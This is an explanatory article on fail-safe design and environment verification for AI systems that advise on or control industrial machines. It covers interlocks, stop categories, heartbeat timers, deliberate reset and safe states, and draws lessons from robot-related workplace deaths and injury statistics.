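# Fail-safe and environment-verification controls for AI systems in factories, warehouses and field service

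## How AI systems come to act on machines, and the basic terms of machine safety

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as refinery pumps, packing robots and the vehicles that carry shelves around a warehouse. Most of it follows fixed rules that an engineer wrote for one installation. AI systems now supply some of the decisions. They diagnose a broken valve for a technician, work out operating conditions for a distillation column, guide a robot's gripper and help route vehicles.

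Each of those decisions is safe only if certain facts hold about the people, objects, energy and equipment in the place where the machine will move. These facts make up the *environment state*. *Environment verification* means checking, with evidence independent of the plan, that they hold when the machine acts. Fail-safe controls bring the machine to a harmless condition when a part breaks or a check fails.

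For a long time, a fence guaranteed the most important safety condition, that nobody was near the machine. Industrial robots used to have large safety zones around them, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* recounts, but some now work close to people. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a mobile warehouse robot called Proteus that shares the floor with workers without physical barriers, and the workers wear no special vests or beacons. Without a fence, another safeguard has to establish that nobody is near each time the robot moves.

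### The terms, applied to one machine

A palletising robot, an arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet, has stopped on a fault in the middle of a shift. It stands in a fenced cell with a gate. A supervisor types a message asking an AI assistant to restart the robot. The assistant can read the cell's data and send a restart request to the cell's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs the control program and switches the outputs, many times a second.

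*Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm, the box hanging from its gripper or the compressed air still in the hoses. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same arm at the same speed therefore poses almost no risk in an empty cell but a high risk when a cleaner is behind the pallet.

An *interlock* is a device or logic rule that prevents an action while a stated condition is unmet. The interlock on the gate keeps the arm from running while the gate is open. A *safety function* is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when somebody opens the gate. Counting the boxes on the pallet is an ordinary function, because a miscount would spoil a delivery rather than put anyone at risk. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously,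 on scales called performance level and safety integrity level. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly when needed.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a particular hazard cannot cause harm. A state that is safe for one hazard may be unsafe for another. For example, cutting all power to the cell stops the arm, but it may also release the vacuum in the gripper and drop the box. *Fail-safe* describes a design in which the foreseeable failures of a part lead to the safe state. A typical example is a brake that springs hold shut and that needs current to open, so the arm stops if the wire breaks.

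Fail-safe design of that kind covers parts that break, but not an AI assistant that sends a restart request because it is wrong about who is in the cell. In that case the wire is intact and the command is valid, so a brake designed to close when current is lost does not close.

### Four arrangements

**An assistant that advises a technician.** In April 2025 the air-conditioner maker Daikin and the engineering group Hitachi began testing a diagnostic assistant at a Daikin factory in Sakai, Japan. According to Hitachi (2025), when a technician with a tablet finds a faulty pump or valve, the assistant gives the likely cause and the repair within ten seconds. The technician does the physical work. In an example from *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*, by two Hitachi researchers (Yoshimura and Nonaka, 2026), a weighing cylinder had taken in 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. A general-purpose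 language model with access to past work records could determine only that some valve was not closing. Given the plant's drawings in machine-readable form and a set method for tracing causes through them, it identified a pair of solenoid valves and one automatic valve to inspect.

The same researchers reported 90% recall for the assistant, compared with 67% without the drawings. Recall here is the share of the experts' answers that appear anywhere in the output, so a wrong suggestion next to the right one doesn't lower the score, though it can send a technician to open a valve unrelated to the fault. The test behind Hitachi's original claim of over 90% accuracy was also small. It covered five failure situations for five types of equipment, and two experienced technicians marked the results.

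**An agent can propose setpoints to a plant.** A setpoint is the value that a controller tries to hold, such as a temperature or flow. The German chemicals business Evonik Oxeno uses AI models in live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models draw on more than a million simulations run beforehand to recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after operators received a dashboard built on such a model in late 2024. The operators review each recommendation and make the adjustment, and the control system then moves the valve. Engineers call a setup *open loop* when the model's output goes to people, and GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) uses the term for a separate Evonik trial.

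In a *closed loop*, the AI system's output goes straight to the plant. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gas. Yokogawa (2025), which built the agents, trained them in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), then connected them through the plant's production control system to use the existing safety functions. It reports early results of 10 to 15% less steam and amine use, about 5% less power use and far less manual intervention by operators. Yokogawa presents the reduced intervention as a benefit, but it also means that a person looks less often. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of results to its control systems, so the operator review at Marl may be temporary.

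In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. According to AWS, Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan uses cameras, force sensors and machine learning to recognise, grasp and place items of any shape. Its motors carry out each grasp too quickly for a person to approve it first. AWS also says that Vulcan is continuously retrained, so the policy running today may not be the one that was tested last month. Vision-language-action models go further, turning camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

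**Software that directs a warehouse fleet.** Amazon has hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses, and in 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, a family of models trained on their movements. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes the warehouse floor as a graph of locations joined by permitted moves. A central coordinator assigns tasks to the robots. Each robot drives forward, turns, loads, unloads or waits, so the tasks are physically carried out by its wheels and lifting gear.

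Amazon claims that DeepFleet will improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. The technical paper tests only how well the models predict what a fleet will do. On seven days of data from seven floors that the models had not seen, the best of four designs forecast the robots' paths 60 seconds ahead with an average position error of 8.68 metres, even after the scoring method had aligned the timing of the predicted and actual paths. The predicted share of time that robots lose to congestion was within 3.4% of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful for easing traffic but far too coarse for avoiding collisions. The paper describes a robot's state by its position, heading, goal and load, but its description of the floor does not include people, so separate safeguards have to keep people and robots apart.

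These arrangements differ in who can check the site in person before an action is taken. The technician in Sakai stands at the machine and can notice a missing guard. An operator in a control room sees mostly instrument readings, often the same ones the model used, so a misleading reading that causes an error in the model's output can also keep the operator from noticing it. When a robot or a closed loop acts, there may be no one checking the site first.

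### The levels of an industrial control system

Control engineers sort plant equipment and networks into levels using a scheme called the Purdue Model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) to show where AI is used. The right-hand column below adds the palletising cell.

| Level | What sits there | Typical AI use | In the palletising example |
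|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data; spotting large deviations | Gate switch, gripper, arm motors |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state | The cell's PLC |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | The line's operator screen |
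| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management; historians, which are databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | The day's production schedule |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis | Customer orders |

The agencies say that predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. That division is less clear in recent products. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is built on a distributed control system, which is level 2 equipment, and Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes it as using LLMs to warn operators of trouble in real time. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology*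 (2025) gives Honeywell's figure for a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where the assistant forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. The average across the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies was 5 to 10 minutes, and operators took the corrective action.

Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have announced agents that would go further and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, although the companies also promise to keep personnel in control of critical decisions. Emerson's new agents are further removed from the equipment and help engineers with process simulation and refinery planning, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026). Several people handle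 a plan of that sort before a valve moves.

Software can affect equipment several levels below the one it runs on. For example, an assistant on a level 3 server can send a restart request to a PLC at level 1, which energises motors at level 0. Readings pass up through the same levels and can arrive late, averaged or missing detail.

### The action cycle

An AI system that acts on a machine, or tells a person how to, repeats a five-step cycle. Each step can introduce a wrong belief, where "belief" means only a value that the software treats as a fact.

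1. **Observe.** The system collects readings, images, records and what people report. A sensor may have failed or may point the wrong way, and some facts have no sensor at all.
2. **Plan.** It works out the steps. The drawings it relies on may not match the plant: Yoshimura and Nonaka list legacy diagrams, inconsistent notation and missing information among the obstacles Hitachi met. A language model can also fill a gap with a plausible invention.
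3. **Check.** Something compares the environment state with the *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before a step may start. A check that reads the same data as the plan will repeat the plan's mistake and approve it.
4. **Act.** The command goes out and the machine moves. The surroundings may have changed since the check.
5. **Confirm.** Fresh readings show whether the action had its effect. The usual error is to take an acknowledgement for a result. A PLC can report that it has switched on the gripper's vacuum while the box slides off, and the false entry "box held" then becomes an observation in the next round.

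In many designs, the AI system gets its information about the plant only through other software. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a design that places a digital twin (a software model of the plant, kept current with live data) between an LLM agent and the equipment. The twin gives the agent the plant's current state and turns the agent's output into operations. If the twin no longer matches the plant, the agent plans from incorrect information, and a check that uses only the twin will not detect the error. The limitations Xia lists include the design's dependence on precise digital representations and a continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions.

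Time is another way in. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which an LLM acts as a slow supervisor above a fast controller. At moments tₖ the LLM issues parameters θ(tₖ), such as targets, limits or thresholds. The controller holds them constant until the next issue and computes its command u from them:

u(t) = κ(x(t), x̂(t); θ(tₖ)),  for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here κ is the control rule, x is the state of the equipment under control, and x̂ is the information the controller receives over the network about neighbouring equipment. The LLM takes a time τ to answer, so θ(tₖ) is based on data from time tₖ − τ. At time t, those data are t − tₖ + τ old. In this model, successive answers are at least τ apart, so the data are at least 2τ old just before each update. They get older still if a call fails, because the controller then keeps the old value. If the LLM takes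 15 seconds, the data are at least 30 seconds old just before each update, which is long enough for a person to open a gate and reach the arm.

The fast controller compensates for some of this because it reads x(t) directly, but only for facts it has sensors to detect. Du and Chan also treat a wrong answer from the LLM as an error of limited size that disturbs the command in proportion, though they offer this as a design template, not a theorem. The template fits a steam flow set slightly too high, but it fits a restart poorly, because the command is yes or no and the LLM cannot be only slightly wrong about whether a person is in the cell.

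### What has to be true before the restart

The assistant has the supervisor's request, the fault message and the cell's data. Before the arm may move, these facts have to hold:

- **Nobody is inside the cell.** Faults draw people in. Whoever came to free a jammed box may still be kneeling behind the pallet.
- **The gate is closed.** This keeps the next person out. It is a separate fact from the one above, since a gate closes just as well behind somebody who has walked in.
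- **The load is secure.** The arm may have stopped with a box in mid-air, or beside a half-built layer that leans. The first movement could throw the one or topple the other.
- **The fault is cleared.** The cause has to be gone, which is more than the message having left the screen. An operator can acknowledge an alarm with the crushed box still in the conveyor.
- **The cell is in the correct mode.** Robots usually have an automatic mode for production and a manual one for setting up and repair. If the selector stands at manual, somebody probably has a reason to be near the arm.

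They also go out of date at very different rates. The mode stays the same until somebody turns the selector, and a cleared jam normally stays cleared for a while. But whether the cell is empty can change between the supervisor's message and the assistant's reply.

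## What happens when a machine acts on a wrong picture of its surroundings

In each of the six deaths described below, someone went to a machine because it had stopped or was not working properly, and it moved while they were within reach. American injury records show the same pattern on a larger scale.

### How often robots injure people at work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots over those 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the government's workplace safety institute, used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal injuries at work, which is compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched the short written description of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided",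 then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved.

Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%), according to the descriptions, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths (59%) occurred during maintenance. The descriptions named the type of maintenance for 17 of these, and 12 of the 17 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People do these jobs when production has stopped, so people nearby are waiting for the robot to restart.

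*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the Severe Injury Reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Typical injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures to the head and torso |
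| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures to the legs and feet |

Mobile robots caused 30% of these accidents but 17% of the deaths in Layne's count. The gap suggests that safeguards have to detect different parts of the body around different machines. It doesn't show that mobile robots are becoming more dangerous, because the two studies cover different years and different degrees of harm. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision avoidance that can detect a single hand or foot.

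Both totals depend on what people recorded. Layne believes his is an undercount, partly because he did not search for terms such as "manipulator", "effector" or "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). The descriptions also became more detailed over time, which may explain why the share mentioning maintenance rose from 42% of the deaths up to 2004 to 73% of the later ones. The share naming the type of robot rose too, from 53% to 91%. Layne treats all such shares as minimums.

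Keyword searches also pick up accidents that have little to do with robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "Robot" list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, and one of those nine is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 keyword matches. Three reviewers read each one and found that only 1,076 (45%) involved a robot.

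The Ohio claims also show how much a count of deaths or severe injuries leaves out. About 85% were for medical treatment only, with no more than seven days off work. The insurer, which covers roughly two-thirds of the state's workers, averaged about 54 robot-related claims a year, while Layne found six deaths in Ohio in 26 years. About three-quarters of the claims involved arms that shared a workspace with people, whereas most of the fatal accidents appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. But claims are a poor measure of control failures, because a fifth of them came from overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, which a better picture of the surroundings would not have prevented.

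All three sources miss near misses, because a restart in which the person jumped clear produces no death, injury report or claim. The sources also don't show how the risk per robot has changed. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each of Layne's five periods, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but Layne has no figure for how many American workers were exposed.

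### Somebody believed that the cell was empty

On 21 September 2026 a robot palletiser developed a fault at a factory of Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi, in Goseong, South Korea. Two workers went into its work area to inspect it. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) gives Ottogi's account from a regulatory disclosure. One worker came out when the inspection was finished, assumed that the other had come out as well, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and trapped the second worker, a contractor's employee in his forties, between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later. (This is a separate accident from a 2023 death in the same county.)

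The police similarly suspect that a colleague in their fifties left first and restarted the machine, wrongly believing the man had followed, according to the newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun). The police are still investigating the colleague and the employer.

*오뚜기 관계사 공장서 40대 노동자 압착 사망…"조사 적극 협조"*, a Yonhap news agency report carried by 세계일보, gives a slightly different account. In this account, workers stopped the robot after a problem in a stacking test and fixed the problem. Everyone was then supposed to leave, but the robot restarted without anyone noticing that the man was still tidying products on the pallet.

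In the first account, the evidence that the cell was empty was that the inspection had ended. In the Yonhap account, it was that the workers had been told to leave. Neither fact establishes that nobody was inside. An assistant would make the same mistake if it read "inspection complete" in a maintenance log and concluded that the cell was empty.

The labour ministry found that nobody had locked the robot's power off and tagged the switch, the standard precaution during repairs (최, 2026, *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, KNN). The ministry also found that the victim normally drove a forklift, a job unrelated to maintaining the robot. Investigators want to know how he came to be working on it.

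SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes an accident on 2 December 2024 in which an 18-year-old entered a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in. While he was cleaning, a coworker who did not know he was inside closed the door, reset the machine from the control panel and started the robot, which killed him.

The entrance sensors had correctly detected someone entering, but a doorway sensor can't detect whether that person is still inside. Closing the door and pressing reset therefore satisfied the controls while he was still in there. Restart interlocks are meant to prevent a machine from restarting in this situation.

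### Somebody believed that the machine would stay still

In June 2016, the assembly line stopped at the Ajin USA plant in Cusseta, Alabama, and Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her, according to an OSHA statement in Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA announced 23 violations, including a lack of procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance.

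A robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one with its power off. A worker can trigger that signal during a repair, for instance by wiping a dirty sensor, which the controller registers as a part arriving. Layne recounts one death in which something unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform then struck the worker. In another, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle automatically while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. A third worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it became active again and crushed him.

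In the light-sensor case, the machine's own information was misleading. A light sensor detects only a change in its beam, and the control program interprets that change as, for example, "the load is in place". If a sleeve or a falling rag breaks the beam, the program registers the load as present and issues a command that is valid on that basis. Fail-safe design does not help here either, because no part has broken.

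At Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan, a safeguard may have caused the false belief. ISS Source's *MI Engine Worker Crushed by Mechanical Arm* (2025) reports that a mechanical arm pinned Ronald Adams, a skilled tradesman, against a conveyor. Sheriff's deputies reached the plant at 1:25 a.m. on 7 April 2025. ClubAlfa's *Corporate Safety Mantras Fail* reports that Adams was repairing a large industrial washer, and cites court filings alleging that a mechanism for keeping the machinery de-energised had been "electronically bypassed".

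That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and ClubAlfa, a motoring site, is a weak source for it. If it is correct, the danger was greater than with no safeguard, because a worker who trusts a bypassed safeguard has a reason to enter the area around a machine that they might avoid or power off if they knew it had no protection.

### The picture was right at the start and wrong later

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the problem was fixed. The employee watched the cell's three robots complete two full cycles without trouble, but entered one robot's space during the third. The robot moved down and struck the employee's head, pushing it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig caused the fatal wound. This account comes from an OSHA summary reproduced in *Employee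 Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents.

OSHA's summary does not explain why the employee stepped forward. In this case the employee had asked for the restart and knew that the robots were running, so the operator was not mistaken about the request. The employee moved after the machine had started, so a single check before the restart would have passed and then been out of date within three cycles.

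Troubleshooting is likely to bring a person close to a moving machine, because someone looking for an intermittent fault wants to watch the machine move from nearby. An AI assistant that suggests running the robot to confirm a repair would be recommending the same arrangement, so it would need to establish where the technician is throughout the test.

### The machine had no information about people

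Robert Williams, a Ford worker, died at a car plant in 1979 in what was, by Layne's account, the first robot-related death in the United States. An automated system at the plant moved parts in and out of tall storage racks. Williams went into the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). The machine kept running, and no one found him for half an hour.

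That half hour suggests that the system had no reading that would show a man was in the rack. Its record of every part in the racks could be accurate and still omit his presence. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) similarly describes most industrial arms as simple machines that carry out a programmed movement regardless of what is in the way, unless a designer adds protection. Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, died in 1981 while trying to fix one.

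At Ford, the system did not know whether anyone was in the storage area, so safety depended on people staying out. A jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, which had designed and built the system, and Litton settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its staff and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. The court did not have to decide whether Ford had kept its promise. As Litton's argument shows, the design relied heavily on a rule about entry, and the vehicles had no other protection when somebody broke or forgot it.

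### Which mistakes can be undone

Injury records include a machine's mistake only if it hurts somebody. A fire at an automated warehouse, such as those at the British online grocer Ocado, would not appear in any of the three datasets unless it injured a worker. Neither would a ruined batch or a gas release into an empty yard.

In a process plant, the time at which someone notices the error can decide whether it is recoverable. Take a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, surrounded by a jacket of coolant. In a simplified model, heat production grows exponentially with temperature, while cooling grows only in proportion to the difference between the reactor and the coolant:

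heat produced = C·e^(−E/RT)

heat removed = UA(T − T_c)

T is the reactor's temperature and T_c is the coolant's, both on an absolute scale. C depends on the amount and type of material, E is the energy barrier of the reaction, and R is the gas constant. U measures how easily heat passes through the wall, and A is the wall's area.

Suppose a controller treats the coolant valve as open because it sent the command to open it, but the valve has stuck. The coolant in the jacket warms up, T_c rises and the reactor gets hotter. If someone frees the valve early, cooling catches up and the temperature falls. Past a certain temperature, the reaction enters a *runaway*, producing heat faster than even full cooling can remove it, and the correct command comes too late. A closed loop that adjusts flows every few seconds can correct many small errors and still be unable to recover from this one.

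The table lists the six deaths alongside less severe outcomes. The last three rows are illustrations. The refrigerant row builds on Hitachi's example of a weighing cylinder that took in too much.

| Setting | False belief | Consequence | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot palletiser, Goseong, 2026 | The second worker has left | Arm traps him against a pallet; he dies | No |
| Robot enclosure, December 2024 | Nobody is inside | Robot kills an 18-year-old | No |
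| Robot station, Ajin USA, 2016 | A stopped robot will stay stopped | Robot crushes a worker | No |
| Engine plant, Dundee, 2025 | The machine is de-energised (if the lawsuit is right) | Arm pins a repairer; he dies | No |
| Test run in a robot cell, 2018 | A person who was clear at the restart is still clear | Robot strikes the person's head; the person dies | No |
| Storage racks, Ford, 1979 | The racks contain only parts | Vehicle crushes a worker | No |
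| Cooled reactor | The coolant valve is open | Overheating, then runaway and possibly a release | Only before heat production outruns cooling |
| Refrigerant filling | The valve has closed | Cylinder holds 530 grams instead of 500 | Yes, by drawing off the excess |
| Warehouse traffic | The aisle ahead will be clear | Robots queue | Yes, apart from the lost time |

A plant can tolerate the software mistakes in the bottom two rows, because the next reading shows the error and the next command corrects it. It can also use them to improve the software. The same approach would be indefensible for a restart with someone in the cell. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is broken down by consequence. An assistant that is right 99 times in 100 could be excellent at routing vehicles but unacceptable as the only check on whether a cell is empty.

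### Whether AI played a part

The accounts of these six deaths do not attribute any of them to modern AI. The Ford system dates from the 1970s. In Goseong and in the 2024 case, a person pressed reset, and in 2018 an operator restarted the robots at the victim's request. The reports describe an abrupt restart at Ajin and an alleged bypass at Dundee, and do not mention a learned model in either case. According to 서울신문, the Goseong robot recognised products before pressing them into their packaging, so it may have used some form of machine vision. But the police suspect that a person mistakenly restarted it.

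The statistics do not show how often learned systems hurt people. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio claims in 2020, before companies began connecting language model agents to industrial equipment. Layne recorded whether a robot was stationary or mobile, and Suresh and colleagues recorded whether it was caged and powered, but neither study recorded whether its control was learned or programmed. Their figures are therefore evidence about robots in general and cannot show whether learned control is safer or more dangerous.

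The older accidents are still a fair guide to one way an AI assistant could kill someone. The colleague in Goseong knew that the inspection was over and restarted the machine on that basis. The assistant in the palletising example has the same task but can see less, since it cannot look behind the pallet or call out a name. If the cell's controls accept a reset from software as they would from a button, they will not catch the assistant's mistake, just as the controls in Goseong did not catch the colleague's.

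Learned perception could add an error that appears in none of the six accounts. A robot that picks up whatever its camera labels as a box can mislabel a crouching person as a box, and it would then move towards that person to pick them up.

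## Reaching a safe state when something fails

In Goseong, at Ajin and in the robot enclosure in December 2024, the machine had already stopped before it killed someone. A stop must therefore bring the machine to its safe state when something goes wrong and keep it there until a person deliberately releases it.

### From the fault to the standstill

Suppose somebody opens the gate of the palletising cell while the arm is moving. A switch on the gate carries current only while the gate is shut, so opening it breaks the circuit. A safety relay, a small controller built for this purpose, detects the loss of current and switches off the contactors, the heavy switches that feed the motors. The brakes lose their current at the same moment and clamp the joints. Spring-return valves in the compressed-air lines move back to their resting position and shut off or vent the air.

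The loss of a signal or of energy triggers each step. A cut cable or a blown fuse has the same effect as an open gate, so the arm stops without software having to detect the fault. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires interlocked guards to work this way, so that the machine stops or does not start if one of their components fails or is missing.

Some faults can leave the current flowing, such as a contactor welding shut or a crushed cable bridging the gate switch. Designers therefore often fit two switches and two contactors, and the relay compares each pair. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts power to the motors, and the relay blocks the next start because the two no longer match.

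A *watchdog timer* switches the outputs off when a program freezes. The timer counts down in separate hardware, and the program has to restart the count at regular intervals to keep it from reaching zero. A *heartbeat* does the same over a network, allowing the machine to move only while messages from another device keep arriving.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documents a heartbeat for a legged robot. An operator's program sets how many devices must check in and how often, and each device then registers and starts checking in. The robot replies to each check-in with a new number, which the device must return in its next check-in with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timeout, so a frozen program that repeats its last message cannot keep the motors on. If any device's timeout expires, the robot turns off motor power.

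The timeout also sets how long the machine can keep moving after the link fails. A vehicle travelling at 1 metre per second with a timeout of 2 seconds covers up to 2 metres before it begins to brake. A shorter timeout reduces that distance, but then a brief radio dropout stops the vehicle. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours, on the one type of device that the robot's firmware checks. Since software version 3.3, users can also run the robot without the service. A heartbeat is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the timeout is known.

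Even a correctly configured heartbeat shows only that a program is running and connected. An AI controller that has mislabelled a person as a box will still send every heartbeat on time.

### Deliberate reset

Closing a robot's safety gate must not restart the robot. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, which restarted the robot, and it struck the worker. A control that required a manual reset would have kept the robot stopped after the signal returned.

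ISO 13849-1, the basic international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets conditions for that reset. The latest edition requires the controls to detect a change in the reset signal, from off to on or from on to off, according to the summary *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. A taped-down button gives a constant signal, so it resets nothing. Kollmorgen, which makes motor drives, adds that a stop must take priority over a start and that resetting the stop must not create a hazard.

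A changing signal doesn't prove that a person changed it, since software can produce the same change. The new edition also partly covers this. According to DGUV, designers must limit remote access so that nobody is endangered by going unnoticed in the hazard zone. In the palletising example, one way to comply is to let the assistant request a start but give it no means of resetting the safety relay. A person then has to press a button that is wired directly to the relay and placed where the whole cell is visible. This prevents the assistant from repeating the Goseong mistake, though a person still could.

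### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

A **Category 0** stop removes power immediately. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the company's robot arms then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related controls have a fault. After such a fault, a more orderly stop might depend on the part that has failed. A machine without brakes coasts instead, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out until it stops moving.

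A **Category 1** stop uses power to brake the machine and then removes it. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, according to a manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the arm's own motors bring it to rest, and the controller cuts power to the drives after about one second. This is the default for the input that stops the robot in automatic mode. The motors are still live during that second, so a braking fault could let the arm keep moving. Schneider Electric describes the braking phase on its drives as not safety-relevant, so the protection has to come from the power cut that follows.

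**Category 2** stops the machine but leaves the power on. OSHA gives the example of a robot that shares its space with people and stands still, under monitoring, while someone is close. Any movement in the safeguarded space during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume without anyone pressing a button if the system confirms that nobody is inside. This saves time and wear, but the restart then depends on a sensor detecting that the space is empty instead of on a deliberate reset.

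If the AI system itself is suspect, its policy should not control the braking in a Category 1 or 2 stop. The motor drives can instead slow the joints by a fixed rule that takes no input from the policy.

### When cutting power creates the hazard

Stop categories deal with the power that moves the machine. Energy also holds parts up, cools them and keeps them balanced, so losing it can create hazards. OSHA notes, for example, that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm on a worker.

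| Machine | What a plain power cut does | A safer response | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum gripper with a box | The suction fades and the box falls | Stop the arm, hold the box, set it down when the area is clear | The vacuum |
| Reactor that produces heat | The coolant pump stops but the reaction goes on | Shut off the feed and run the coolant at full flow | The coolant supply |
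| Legged robot on its feet | The legs give way | Stop, sit down, then cut power | Leg motors and balance control, for a few seconds |
| Vehicle in front of an emergency exit | The vehicle stays there with its brakes on | Drive slowly to a marked bay, then stop | Drive, steering and detection of people |

To choose a safe state, engineers list the hazards and work out which condition removes each one. They then decide which hazard takes priority when two conditions conflict. According to DGUV, the specification of a safety function must include the triggering event, the reaction, the time allowed to reach the safe state, the behaviour on loss of energy, the conditions for a restart and the order of priority between functions that could conflict.

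Stopping the palletising arm protects a person beside it but not a person under the box. DGUV allows designers to use separate functions for when energy is available and when it is not, and it mentions non-return valves and extra mechanical brakes for the second case. A non-return valve at the suction cups holds the vacuum when the pump stops. But air leaks through cardboard, so the valve only delays the box's fall, and people still have to stay out from under the load until the box is on the pallet.

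The reactor needs valves that fail in opposite directions. If they lose air or current, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the coolant valve. If every valve closed on failure, the cooling would stop and the runaway described earlier would start. Opening the coolant valve does not by itself make coolant flow, so the pump needs a backup power supply or the plant needs a raised tank that drains by gravity.

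Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt power cut makes the company's robot drop, and recommends a stop in which the robot sits down first. Sitting down requires working legs, so a robot with a failed leg motor may have no better option than to fall. Boston Dynamics also says that sending a new heartbeat configuration erases the registered devices, and that the robot then behaves as if one of them had ordered an immediate power cut. A routine software change could therefore make a standing robot drop.

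A vehicle is right to stop when someone walks in front of it, but not to stay there during a fire if it is blocking the way out. Its safe state therefore depends on where it is and whether an alarm is sounding, and its information about either could be wrong. A simpler design is to have the routing software never let vehicles wait near an exit. A vehicle can still break down while crossing that area, so staff also need a way to release its brakes and push it clear.

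Brakes that clamp when power is lost also hold the arm against anyone it has already pinned. The EU Machinery Regulation requires a machine's instructions to cover the means for "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". It also allows some circuits to stay live during maintenance, for example to hold parts, if special steps protect the operator.

### Carrying on in a reduced mode

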